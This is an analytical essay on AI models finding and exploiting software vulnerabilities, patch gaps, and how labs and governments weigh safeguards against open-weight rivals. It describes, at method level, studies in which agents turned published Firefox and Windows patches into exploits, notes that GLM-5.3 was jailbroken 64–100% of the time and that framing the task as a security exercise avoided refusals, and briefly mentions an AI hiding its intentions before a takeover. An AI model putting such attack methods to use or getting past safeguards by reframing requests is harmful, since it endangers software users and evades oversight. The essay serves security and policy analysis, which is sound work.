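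Through 2025 Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month, and in February and March 2026 it fixed 60 to 70 a month. In April it fixed 423, about as many as in the previous 14 months together, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mythos Preview, a restricted model, found 271 of them in its first trial, and Mozilla rated 180 of those as high severity. Outsiders reported another 41. Mozilla's staff found the remaining 111, about a third with Mythos, a third with other models and a third by older methods such as fuzzing. So Mythos found roughly 310 of the 423, and Mozilla would have found some of those later by other means.

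More than 100 people contributed code to this effort, and few software projects have that many people available. The number of repairs is also a poor measure of how many attacks they prevented. Mozilla rates a bug as high severity if it crashes the browser in certain ways, without checking whether an attacker could use it, and an attacker usually has to combine several bugs to take over Firefox.

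In April, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argued that a program contains a finite number of flaws and that defenders can now find them all. In November, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Cyber had identified 81 more unknown flaws in Firefox, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026), so defenders had not yet found them all. Mythos had found more than 81, which could mean that fewer flaws remained by November or that OpenAI searched less.

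### Project Glasswing's totals

Mozilla's results are part of a much larger effort. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives Mythos to companies and open-source projects so they can search important software for flaws. OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports Anthropic's largest figure for Glasswing, at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities found between April and July. The figure doesn't show how many of them the partners fixed.

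Outsiders can track repairs only in open-source software, where Anthropic searches for flaws itself and publishes the totals. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of fixes for 629. The table shows these figures with two others from the same date.

| Stage | Open-source flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude reported a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms checked it | 6,376 |
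| Anthropic reported it to the project's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Maintainers published a fix | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore fixed about 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported, up from 6% (97 of 1,596) in May. But the number of reported flaws without a known fix tripled over those months, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) copied the May figures from the same page.

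The security company VulnCheck is harsher. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them after early September. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German trade site KIberblick, attributes the difference to how fixes are counted. Anthropic's public ledger marks 217 findings as fixed, while the 629 include every flaw for which a fix appeared after the report, whether or not the maintainers replied. The larger number is the better measure of repair, though VulnCheck is right that flaws have been found faster than they have been fixed.

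VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 published vulnerabilities it credits to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. The low figure could also mean that the programme worked, because flaws that defenders repaired before anyone attacked them would count as unexploited.

The open-source record probably makes Glasswing look worse than it was. As KIberblick notes, these counts omit flaws that companies like Microsoft or Cisco find in their own software and quietly repair. A company with paid engineers and control over its own servers can fix flaws much faster than volunteers. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026), though that is the company's account of its own work.

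### Why so many reports are still waiting

A shortage of people limits how quickly flaws in open-source software can be handled. Anthropic says human review is the step that limits its pace, and it has confirmed flaws that it hasn't had the capacity to report. In October it opened a scanning service that sends unchecked reports to projects that ask for them. It has sent nearly 5,000 of these reports, leaving maintainers to do the checking.

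AI vulnerability reports have both helped and burdened the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In May, they spent hours checking five "confirmed" Mythos findings and were left with one minor flaw. Of 34 later reports that curl published, they rejected 19, rated six as minor and had nine still to assess. Claude also tends to overrate severity, which makes it hard for overworked maintainers to tell which reports are urgent. In one comparison that VulnCheck cites, Claude classed 91.5% of its findings as high or critical, while maintainers put only 51.3% in those categories.

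Better reports help get flaws fixed. KIberblick runs a small scanning project that checks every finding and supplies proof before a maintainer sees it. It has reported 120 flaws to 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. The sample is tiny and the site has an interest in the result, but the gap between 80% and 12% is large. Agents can also draft the repair, although The Hacker News warns that AI-written patches sometimes introduce new flaws, so a person still has to read them.

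Meanwhile, the deadlines for fixing software flaws are getting shorter. Researchers who find a flaw usually keep it secret for a set period while the maintainers repair it. Google's Project Zero will publish flaws after 90 days, or from 2028, after 30 days, whether or not a fix exists, according to *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (Zorz, 2026). Anthropic plans a 30-day period for serious flaws from January 2027. There is a good case for shorter deadlines, because secrecy protects less when attackers' agents can find the same flaw independently, but if a maintainer misses the deadline, the flaw becomes public before it is fixed.

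### How a fix reveals the flaw

Publishing a fix for a security flaw also helps attackers find the flaw. Anyone who compares the old version of the program with the new one can see which lines changed. That narrows the search from millions of lines to a few dozen, and often makes clear what went wrong. Attackers can then target everyone still running the old version. Security researchers call the period between the release of a fix and when users install it the patch gap.

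Exploiting N-days, which are flaws that have already been made public, used to be slow, specialised work. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic cite a 2020 analysis in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 such flaws. They tested how much faster models could do it. Given 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview built eight working exploits in about 12 hours. It built the first in under an hour, whereas Mozilla took 18 days after publishing that fix to ship it to users. Opus 4.8, with its safeguards off, built two.

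Mythos could turn patches into exploits even when the source code was secret. Given 21 patches for the core of Windows and only the compiled program to work from, it built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at a cost of about $2,000 each.

Agents can sometimes find a flaw without seeing the patch. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an open-source developer whose own agents found one from a rough idea of what it concerned, before any public fix existed.

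### Epoch AI's Firefox study

In June, only a restricted model could reliably turn public security fixes into working exploits. On 29 October, Epoch AI published a test of whether an open-weight model could now do the same. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) summarise the results in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*.

Mozilla puts security fixes into Firefox's public source code before it ships them, and describes them as ordinary improvements to avoid attracting attention. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 a Firefox release, some simple tools and all the information that was public on the release day. They told it to look for fixes that hadn't yet reached users, and left it to work alone for up to 48 hours. It had to pick out the security fixes, decide which flaws to use, and build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker. The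 visitor only had to open the page.

GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six releases current between 17 September and 26 October. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours, and a successful attack cost about $1,000 per release at the providers' prices. None of the providers, including Z.ai, refused or blocked anything, but the researchers had presented the task as a security exercise. This is consistent with tests by Fasano and colleagues, in which simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time.

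The $1,000 doesn't include preparation. The Firefox research cost more than $100,000 in all, including early trials and building a realistic offline environment. A criminal group might spend less by skipping some of the scientific care, but it couldn't start from nothing with $1,000. The researchers also spent around $100,000 on Chrome without a comparable success. They don't regard this as good evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might have worked.

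Published fixes alone did not let GLM-5.3 attack the most recent Firefox releases. It also needed a flaw that nobody had published, which it rediscovered by itself in every attempt, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). Mozilla closed the flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October, after Epoch AI reported it, and similar attacks should now be harder. Hiding fixes until they ship would therefore remove much, but not all, of the help an attacker gets.

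GLM-5.3 and Mythos are hard to rank from these two studies because the tests differed. Epoch AI set the harder task, since GLM-5.3 had to find the relevant fixes and defeat the whole browser, while Anthropic gave Mythos each patch and had it attack only the JavaScript engine. But GLM-5.3 could choose the easiest route into each release, while Anthropic counted how many separate patches Mythos could exploit.

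The date matters more for lead time, because GLM-5.3 broke these releases five months after Mozilla's clean-up in April. Removing hundreds of old flaws evidently didn't make Firefox safe from an open-weight agent, since each new batch of fixes gave the agent a starting point. The clean-up may still have made such attacks harder. Researchers could measure this by running GLM-5.3 against a Firefox release from early 2026 and a recent one, without showing it any later fixes.

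### Getting the fix installed

Users still have to install each fix. Firefox is close to the best case because it downloads updates automatically and users only have to restart it. The following times come from Xiao and colleagues and KIberblick, except the time for companies. That is a Verizon figure quoted in Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026).

| Delay | Typical length |
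|---|---|
| Firefox fix waits for a release, early 2026 | 19 days (median) |
| Windows update reaches 90% of devices in a well-managed fleet | 7 days |
| Company installs the fix for a critical flaw | 43 days (median) |
| Router or phone receives an update | Often weeks or months |

Firefox and Chrome have since moved to weekly updates. Even so, an attacker who needs two days to turn a newly published fix into an exploit could have most of a week to use it against everyone, and about 40 days against a typical company. Neglect is only part of the reason companies are slow. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that they also have to test many patches in case one crashes something important, and that installing them often means taking a system offline. The median time to install a patch was 32 days in 2024, so companies were already getting slower before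 this year's flood of fixes.

For most software, slow installation limits the benefit of lead time. A fix had to ship by about mid-July to reach the median company before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, so defenders had a little over three of the original five months to ship one. The slower half of companies needed it sooner. In volunteer-run projects, a shortage of people to check reports and write fixes causes the first delay, and installation adds another.

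Fixes released before open models caught up also protected users better than the same fixes would now. In May, few attackers could turn a published patch into an exploit within a day, so a company that took six weeks to install it ran a modest risk. The same delay is much more dangerous now. Most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic has reported still have no known fix, and maintainers will have to publish one when attackers can use open agents to study it.

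In August, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners early access, Axios reported. Two weeks is long enough to find flaws and perhaps to fix the worst of them, but a typical company takes three times that long to install a fix.

Attackers are already using open-weight agents to exploit newly disclosed flaws. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, describes one such attack. On 31 August, an operator used a few hundred agents running on a cheap open-weight model to attack a print-management program common in schools. The agents wrote exploits for two flaws disclosed four days earlier and broke into the first victim in under four hours. The security company GreyNoise eventually counted 395 compromised organisations in 48 countries.

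In November, Google reported finding a tool built to turn security patches into exploits (Laurente-Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits*). *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the tool watched popular web applications for updates and launched its attacks with no person involved.

### Systems that may never get a fix

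Some machines will stay exposed no matter how long the lead time lasts. Xiao and colleagues point to industrial control systems, medical devices and internet-connected appliances. Owners of these machines may be allowed to stop them only at fixed times, or may depend on the manufacturer for updates, which some manufacturers no longer provide. The software developer who writes jyn.dev gives the example of a power grid running Windows Server 2012, which fixing Linux would not protect.

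Old flaws in such systems are becoming easier to exploit. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and built working exploits for 948 of them. That model is closed, but if open-weight models follow with roughly the present lag, devices that stopped receiving updates years ago will soon face many ready-made attacks.

Owners of these systems can still use the time to limit the damage. They can disconnect machines that don't need the internet, divide a network so that one break-in doesn't open all of it, and practise restoring from backups. They can do this without knowing which flaw an attacker will use, but they need money and staff, and jyn.dev argues that hospitals and local governments will need public funding for it.

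### Fraud and biology

Lead time helps less against fraud, where open agents may barely trail closed ones. Defenders also have no patch that removes a weakness for good, because a fraudster whose story stops working can invent another. Banks do have one advantage over software companies, which is that their customers don't have to install anything. If a bank holds large payments to new recipients for a day, the rule protects all its customers at once.

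In biology, the most important defences take longer to put in place than open models take to catch up. Covid-19 vaccines were the fastest ever developed, but getting from the virus's genome to the first authorisation of a fully tested one, in Britain, still took about eleven months. Vaccinating people took many months more. The developers also knew which virus they were targeting, while someone preparing for misuse of AI would have to guess. Some other defences are quicker. Companies that make DNA to order can tighten their checks on customers and sequences within months, and each company's change covers every order it receives. A few months' warning would therefore do more to keep dangerous materials from people who would misuse them than to protect the public after a pathogen had been released.

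## How developers and governments apply the argument

A company that sells agents could relax its own safeguards because open-weight models are available, and OpenAI has a written rule for doing so. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) lets the company lower the safeguards it requires if another leading developer releases a system with "High or Critical capability" and no comparable protection.

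OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the change would not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that the rule drew immediate criticism.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than a rival requires little when the rival's model is open-weight. Nobody monitors a self-hosted model, so almost any monitoring of a closed agent would satisfy that condition. The condition about overall risk matters much more. In the invented example, once open agents are as good as the closed one, dropping the safeguards raises the number of successful attacks from 84 to 100. OpenAI doesn't define "meaningfully", so it could argue either that this 19% increase meaningfully raises overall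 risk or that it doesn't.

The rule also applies only to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. None of the recorded attacks came close to that scale. OpenAI handles ordinary theft and fraud under other policies, even though fraud is probably where blocked users lose least by switching to an open agent.

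Rivals' models can also affect OpenAI's decisions in a less conspicuous way. Before a release, its Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, partly by considering "the baseline risk from other deployments". The group could accept weaker safeguards at this stage without using the rule about rivals. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but it wouldn't have to say that it had reduced the safeguards.

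OpenAI has recently become stricter. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold. It was responding to the Hugging Face break-in and to early signs that Astra might be Critical for hacking. Most of the changes concern what models do during training and testing, not what customers do with them.

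Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is also rewriting the framework. The August announcement doesn't mention the rule about rivals, so it is unclear whether OpenAI will keep it. OpenAI was still using the existing framework on 1 September, when it rated Astra Critical and required stronger safeguards for it.

### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic has changed its position more than OpenAI. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". The promise didn't depend on what other companies did. Anthropic replaced that version with a third in February 2026, and version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in force since 8 July.

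Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer pauses to build safeguards while others continue, the least careful companies determine how fast the industry moves, and the careful one loses its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic therefore now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't.

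The new policy requires Anthropic to explain certain decisions rather than listing conditions for relaxing a safeguard. The requirement applies if Anthropic believes that systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small. Anthropic must then describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how much the comparison influenced its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Otherwise, the chief executive and one other officer can approve it.

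Anthropic's definition of marginal risk analysis refers to risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Risks from published weights fit that description, but risks from a rival's poorly safeguarded commercial agent fit it much less well. Applied strictly, the definition would stop companies from using each other's weak safeguards as an excuse, but Anthropic decides what counts as unavoidable.

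Anthropic says that, regardless of what competitors do, it will maintain or improve its protections against helping people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, even if an open-weight model offers the same help. It also says that if it has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Being more cautious when ahead is consistent with marginal reasoning, because restricting an ability prevents the most harm when nobody else offers it.

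The policy sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research, but not for hacking by customers. Anthropic's best-known use of marginal reasoning in hacking is its decision to let Fable's customers look for flaws that many other models could also find. That is a product decision, and the requirement for board approval probably doesn't cover it.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, cautiously welcomes the change. GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep, but it worries that others will use Anthropic's example as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A competitor could easily copy the freedom to consider rivals without copying the reports that Anthropic has to publish when it uses that freedom.

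### Fixed and moving baselines

OpenAI and Anthropic both judge whether some abilities are dangerous by comparison with a baseline from a fixed date, but they judge safeguards and releases partly by comparison with the models that exist now.

| Decision | What the company compares with |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: whether a model gives novices High-level help with biological or chemical weapons | Tools available in 2021 |
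| OpenAI: whether a model reaches High for AI self-improvement | Its own researchers' work in 2024 |
| Anthropic: whether a model can replace the scarce experts needed for a novel weapon | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI: whether a release has sufficient safeguards | Other developers' current models, among other things |
| Anthropic: whether to go ahead when industry-wide risk is high | Risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose |

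Fixing the baseline at a date keeps new releases from shifting it. If a model would have given a novice dangerous new help in 2021, it still counts as dangerous after five competitors have matched it. OpenAI uses similar reasoning to choose which risks to track. It says Meta's framework partly informed its criteria, one of which is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that people couldn't have caused it with the tools of about 2021. But safeguards can still weaken over time, because OpenAI and Anthropic can take current models into account when setting them.

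### The European code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers can assess and reduce the most serious risks from their models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets the code and a similar California law, and it has no equivalent of the rule about rivals. OpenAI says that if a model's remaining risk is unacceptable, it won't deploy the model without further safeguards. The framework also covers smaller disasters than the *Preparedness Framework* does, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

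The code does allow one kind of comparison between models. OpenAI cites the code's rule on "similarly safe or safer" models as a reason it might not need to update a risk report. The wording implies that the other model is itself safe, so a dangerous open-weight model wouldn't qualify. As OpenAI applies it, the rule reduces the reporting a developer has to do but doesn't remove any safeguards.

Google DeepMind (2025) has also written explicit decisions about acceptable risk into its framework, and in April 2026 it added new capability levels in some fields.

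OpenAI names a baseline year for biology but not for hacking, so its hacking baseline could change as public tools improve. The lowest hacking tier includes models whose help is "equivalent to publicly available resources", while the next covers models that remove "existing bottlenecks" for small organisations. OpenAI doesn't say whether an open-weight agent counts as a publicly available resource, or whether a bottleneck still counts as existing if such an agent has already removed it. Naming a year would settle both questions.

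### Comparing agents instead of models

An agent's danger depends on its tools, accounts and hosting as well as its model, and these documents reflect that when they cover a company's own products. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers new agents that substantially extend what AI can do, and OpenAI tests capabilities with the best scaffolds available. Under its framework for European and Californian law, OpenAI updates a report if connecting a model to the company's other systems materially increases the risk. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry cover harm through any "product surfaces", which would include an agent's browser or command line.

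The rules are much less specific about how a developer should compare its agent with a rival's. If an open-weight model gets the same score as a closed one on a test of building exploits, removing the closed agent's safeguards would still help a novice considerably, because that agent comes with a working scaffold and hardware.

Removing the safeguards on commercial agents would make little difference to a criminal group that already runs its own agents. The group might even prefer its own set-up, because the commercial provider keeps records. The comparison can also understate what open-weight agents can do, since a free scaffold with good tools may make up for a weaker open model on some jobs.

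OpenAI could get a more useful answer by giving testers of different skill levels the same budget and time. Some would use its agent without the safeguard in question, and others would assemble an open-weight agent. The difference in their success would reflect the risk its rule covers much more closely than a gap between two benchmark scores. OpenAI would also have to decide how to rank different kinds of safeguard. It isn't clear whether an agent that refuses often but has no account monitoring is more or less protective than one that refuses little but bans customers quickly.

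### Z.ai's staged release

Developers of open-weight models can't adjust most safeguards after release, so they have to decide beforehand. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two weeks before publishing its weights and spent that time evaluating the model's safety with selected security partners, who used it in controlled environments.

Z.ai argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have tools like Mythos too. Axios reports that the company said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high severity, including some in the Linux kernel. It also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. These figures support Z.ai's claim that its models are useful to defenders, but they don't include how many of the flaws were fixed.

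The news reporters Baptista and Chen write that Z.ai also added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the training comes with the weights. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people would use or modify the model after release.

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 about three weeks after Z.ai released the weights, too late to change the decision to release them, though defenders could still use the findings. A longer delay before release would have let Z.ai take outside results into account, but it would also have kept the model from defenders who weren't among the selected partners for longer.

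Other developers of open-weight models, including OpenAI with gpt-oss and Moonshot with Kimi K3.1 Pro, have justified releases by comparing their models with closed ones. But a less capable open model can still give criminals abilities they didn't have, because anyone can remove its refusals, while customers can use a closed model only with its safeguards on.

This kind of comparison can also weaken safeguards on both closed and open agents. Suppose a company launches a closed agent with a dangerous new ability and strict safeguards. Months later, another company publishes the weights of an agent with the same ability, because the ability no longer extends the frontier. The first company then relaxes its safeguards because the ability is now freely available. Each company has followed a rule that sounds reasonable, but together they have removed every restriction on the ability.

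### The open letter and Anthropic's statement

In the summer of 2026, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Intel, Amazon, Meta, Hugging Face and more than a hundred other companies signed an open letter in support of open-weight AI. Scott Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, summarises the supporters' argument that criminals will get open-weight models whatever the law says, and that honest people can use the same models to defend themselves.

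The claim about criminals is true of weights that are already public. It is less certain for future ones, because few organisations can train a leading model, and none has to publish it. The claim about defence holds only if defenders gain at least as much as attackers. Hugging Face gained as a defender when it analysed its break-in, but an open agent also broke into every Firefox release that Epoch AI gave it. Supporters of open weights need evidence about which of these cases is more typical.

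Anthropic didn't sign the letter. In a separate statement, it supported "open-weights models that don't have dangerous capabilities". Alexander calls this ambiguous because the industry expected open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. By the standard of Anthropic's researchers, GLM-5.3 had them by August. A strict reading would therefore exclude the best open-weight models, while a looser one might exclude very few.

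Anthropic's position works in practice only if developers can keep dangerous abilities out of a model without making it much worse at ordinary work. That may be possible in parts of biology, but Moonshot's attempt to separate hacking ability from programming ability had only a small effect.

### Brockman's warning

OpenAI signed the letter, but its president, Greg Brockman, also warned about open-weight models on 17 August. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a DeepLearning.AI article, Brockman linked to the launch of GLM-5.3 and wrote that open-weight models that hack nearly as well as the best models would likely "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". A company can support open weights in general and still worry about one ability. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in how people view a free competitor, which is a reason to check the claim rather than dismiss it.

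Brockman is right only if a shortage of capable tools was holding attackers back. The DeepLearning.AI article suggests that people may be more alarmed than the threat warrants, and cites the American and British institutes' tests of Kimi K3. Those tests are weak evidence about GLM-5.3, which is much better than Kimi K3 at building exploits. Later events, including the attack on print-management software two weeks after the warning and Epoch AI's Firefox results, mostly support Brockman. But one campaign and one study don't show how much the total number of attacks has changed.

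Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, had warned about an earlier model. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he argues that no single difficult task limits most of the criminal economy. An agent running privately could help with many ordinary tasks at once, such as breaking into networks and extending access to more machines. If so, a criminal could gain more from a fairly good open agent than from a much better closed one with strict safeguards.

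The recorded attacks partly support Saxe's argument, because the agents that attacked Taiwan's government used familiar methods. But the local models that the operator in Taiwan switched to were less effective, which is evidence against the argument. The argument will become stronger as good models become cheaper to run.

### Waiting until harm appears

Alexander expects open-weight AI to prove unsustainable in the long run but opposes spending political effort on a ban now. The public, Alexander argues, dislikes paying to prevent a disaster and tends to overreact after one, as it did after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so campaigners should push for early action only where waiting for the first disaster would be too late. Alexander thinks a takeover by superintelligent AI requires early action because such a system would hide its intentions until it was ready. Action on hacking can wait,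 in Alexander's view, because hacking would cause billions of dollars in damage and prompt governments to act long before the internet collapsed.

Biological attacks are harder to fit into this argument. Alexander observes that the median number of deaths in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist incidents by non-state groups is zero, and argues that AI would make attackers twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, so the first slightly worse attack would provoke a ban. Alexander concedes that attacks may be so rare, and AI may improve so quickly, that nobody attempts one between those two points. But Alexander thinks AI would also make attempts more frequent, and that hacking alone would give enough warning.

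The case therefore depends on harm arriving gradually and on people recognising its source. The second condition is doubtful. Months after the attack on Taiwan's government, nobody had publicly identified the model, and a government can't react to open weights if it doesn't know attackers used them.

A late ban would also leave existing copies in circulation, which makes waiting a better policy for hacking than for biology. These copies may be tolerable for hacking, because defenders can keep repairing software while the banned models stay at the same level. They are much worse for biology, because if the first serious attack used published weights, the next attacker could use them too, and the ban would prevent only improvements to the models.

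Alexander's argument also depends on closed models staying about six months ahead, which would give their developers time to warn everyone and prepare. The measured lag is about that long, but some of the necessary defences take much longer.

### Whether a lead of a year or less is enough

*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a February 2026 essay, argues that leading figures in AI leave open-weight models out of their plans. Its main example is *The Adolescence of Technology*, a nearly 20,000-word essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei proposed training models to behave well, blocking dangerous answers with classifiers, and keeping powerful AI from hostile users. He never discussed open-weight models, for which these defences largely fail.

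The essay includes a reply from Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, to an earlier version of this criticism. Kokotajlo imagined a small laboratory publishing the equivalent of a February 2027 model in 2028. He argued that by then an "army of superintelligences" would be working for governments and could probably find and shut down a terrorist group. Even if the group released something, he argued, those systems could limit the damage.

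Both sides accept that open models will probably stay only a short time behind closed ones, but they disagree about how much a lead of a year or less is worth. Kokotajlo thinks progress is about to become so fast that a year's lead will be overwhelming. The essay answers that governments would need worldwide surveillance to use the lead this way, that no country could impose such surveillance alone, and that today's closed models are nowhere near powerful enough to substitute for it.

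So far the evidence supports the essay, since defenders' lead in 2026 was too short for them to fix most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported. This doesn't rule out Kokotajlo's scenario, which involves much stronger systems. The essay recommends using the remaining time to look for alternatives, and doesn't call for regulation of open models today.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei argues that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them. This is largely true of closed agents, but a developer of open-weight models controls much less, mainly what the model learns and whether to publish it.

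### The American debate over Chinese models

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so the argument in Washington is partly about competition with China. According to Alexander, some members of the Trump administration lean against open weights for that reason but haven't asked for a complete ban. In August, Axios reported that the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. As of early December there was no ban, and anyone could still download the leading Chinese weights.

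One argument for mild measures is that Chinese models are inferior copies. The White House said in a memorandum of 23 April that models made by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original" but look comparable on selected tests. A day later, Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer always true, citing GLM-5.1's hacking ability as an example.

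The government's own testers soon published results that fit Lebovic's view better. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about as good overall as a closed model from December 2025, but as good at hacking as one from February 2026. It was therefore less far behind in hacking than overall, whereas one would expect it to be further behind in hacking if copying had left out the dangerous skills.

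In June, some people doubted that there was much of a threat. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) quotes Pukar Hamal, head of SecurityPal AI, as saying that China lacked the advanced chips and data to build a competitive leading model. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since made that claim hard to defend. Axios also pointed out that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without models like Mythos, and that the security company Aisle claimed its own agents beat Mythos in several tests. If that is generally true, restricting the best models withholds less from skilled attackers than the models' developers suggest. The models could still be dangerous in the hands of people who lack the researchers' skill.

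The case for banning Chinese weights in the United States depends on whether American law can reach the people who misuse them. An American ban would not have stopped the hacker in Zhuhai, who used DeepSeek's own servers, or the operator in Taiwan, who ran models on private hardware. But it would have affected Hugging Face, which needed GLM-5.2 to investigate its break-in. American companies would have to fall back on American open-weight models, the best of which was about six months behind the closed ones in December. A ban could still deter casual users if it made American download sites and cloud companies remove the weights.

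OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a short period in which AI may give defenders an advantage. OpenAI wants governments to require developers, businesses that offer AI products, hosting companies and users to secure the systems they control.

Including hosting companies matters because they let people run strong open-weight models without buying hardware. If governments also required these companies to look for attacks and close the attackers' accounts, criminals would have to find a foreign host or run a model themselves. This would reduce misuse only if many attackers depend on hosts within reach of the law. Investigators could check this by recording which model was used in each attack and where it was running.
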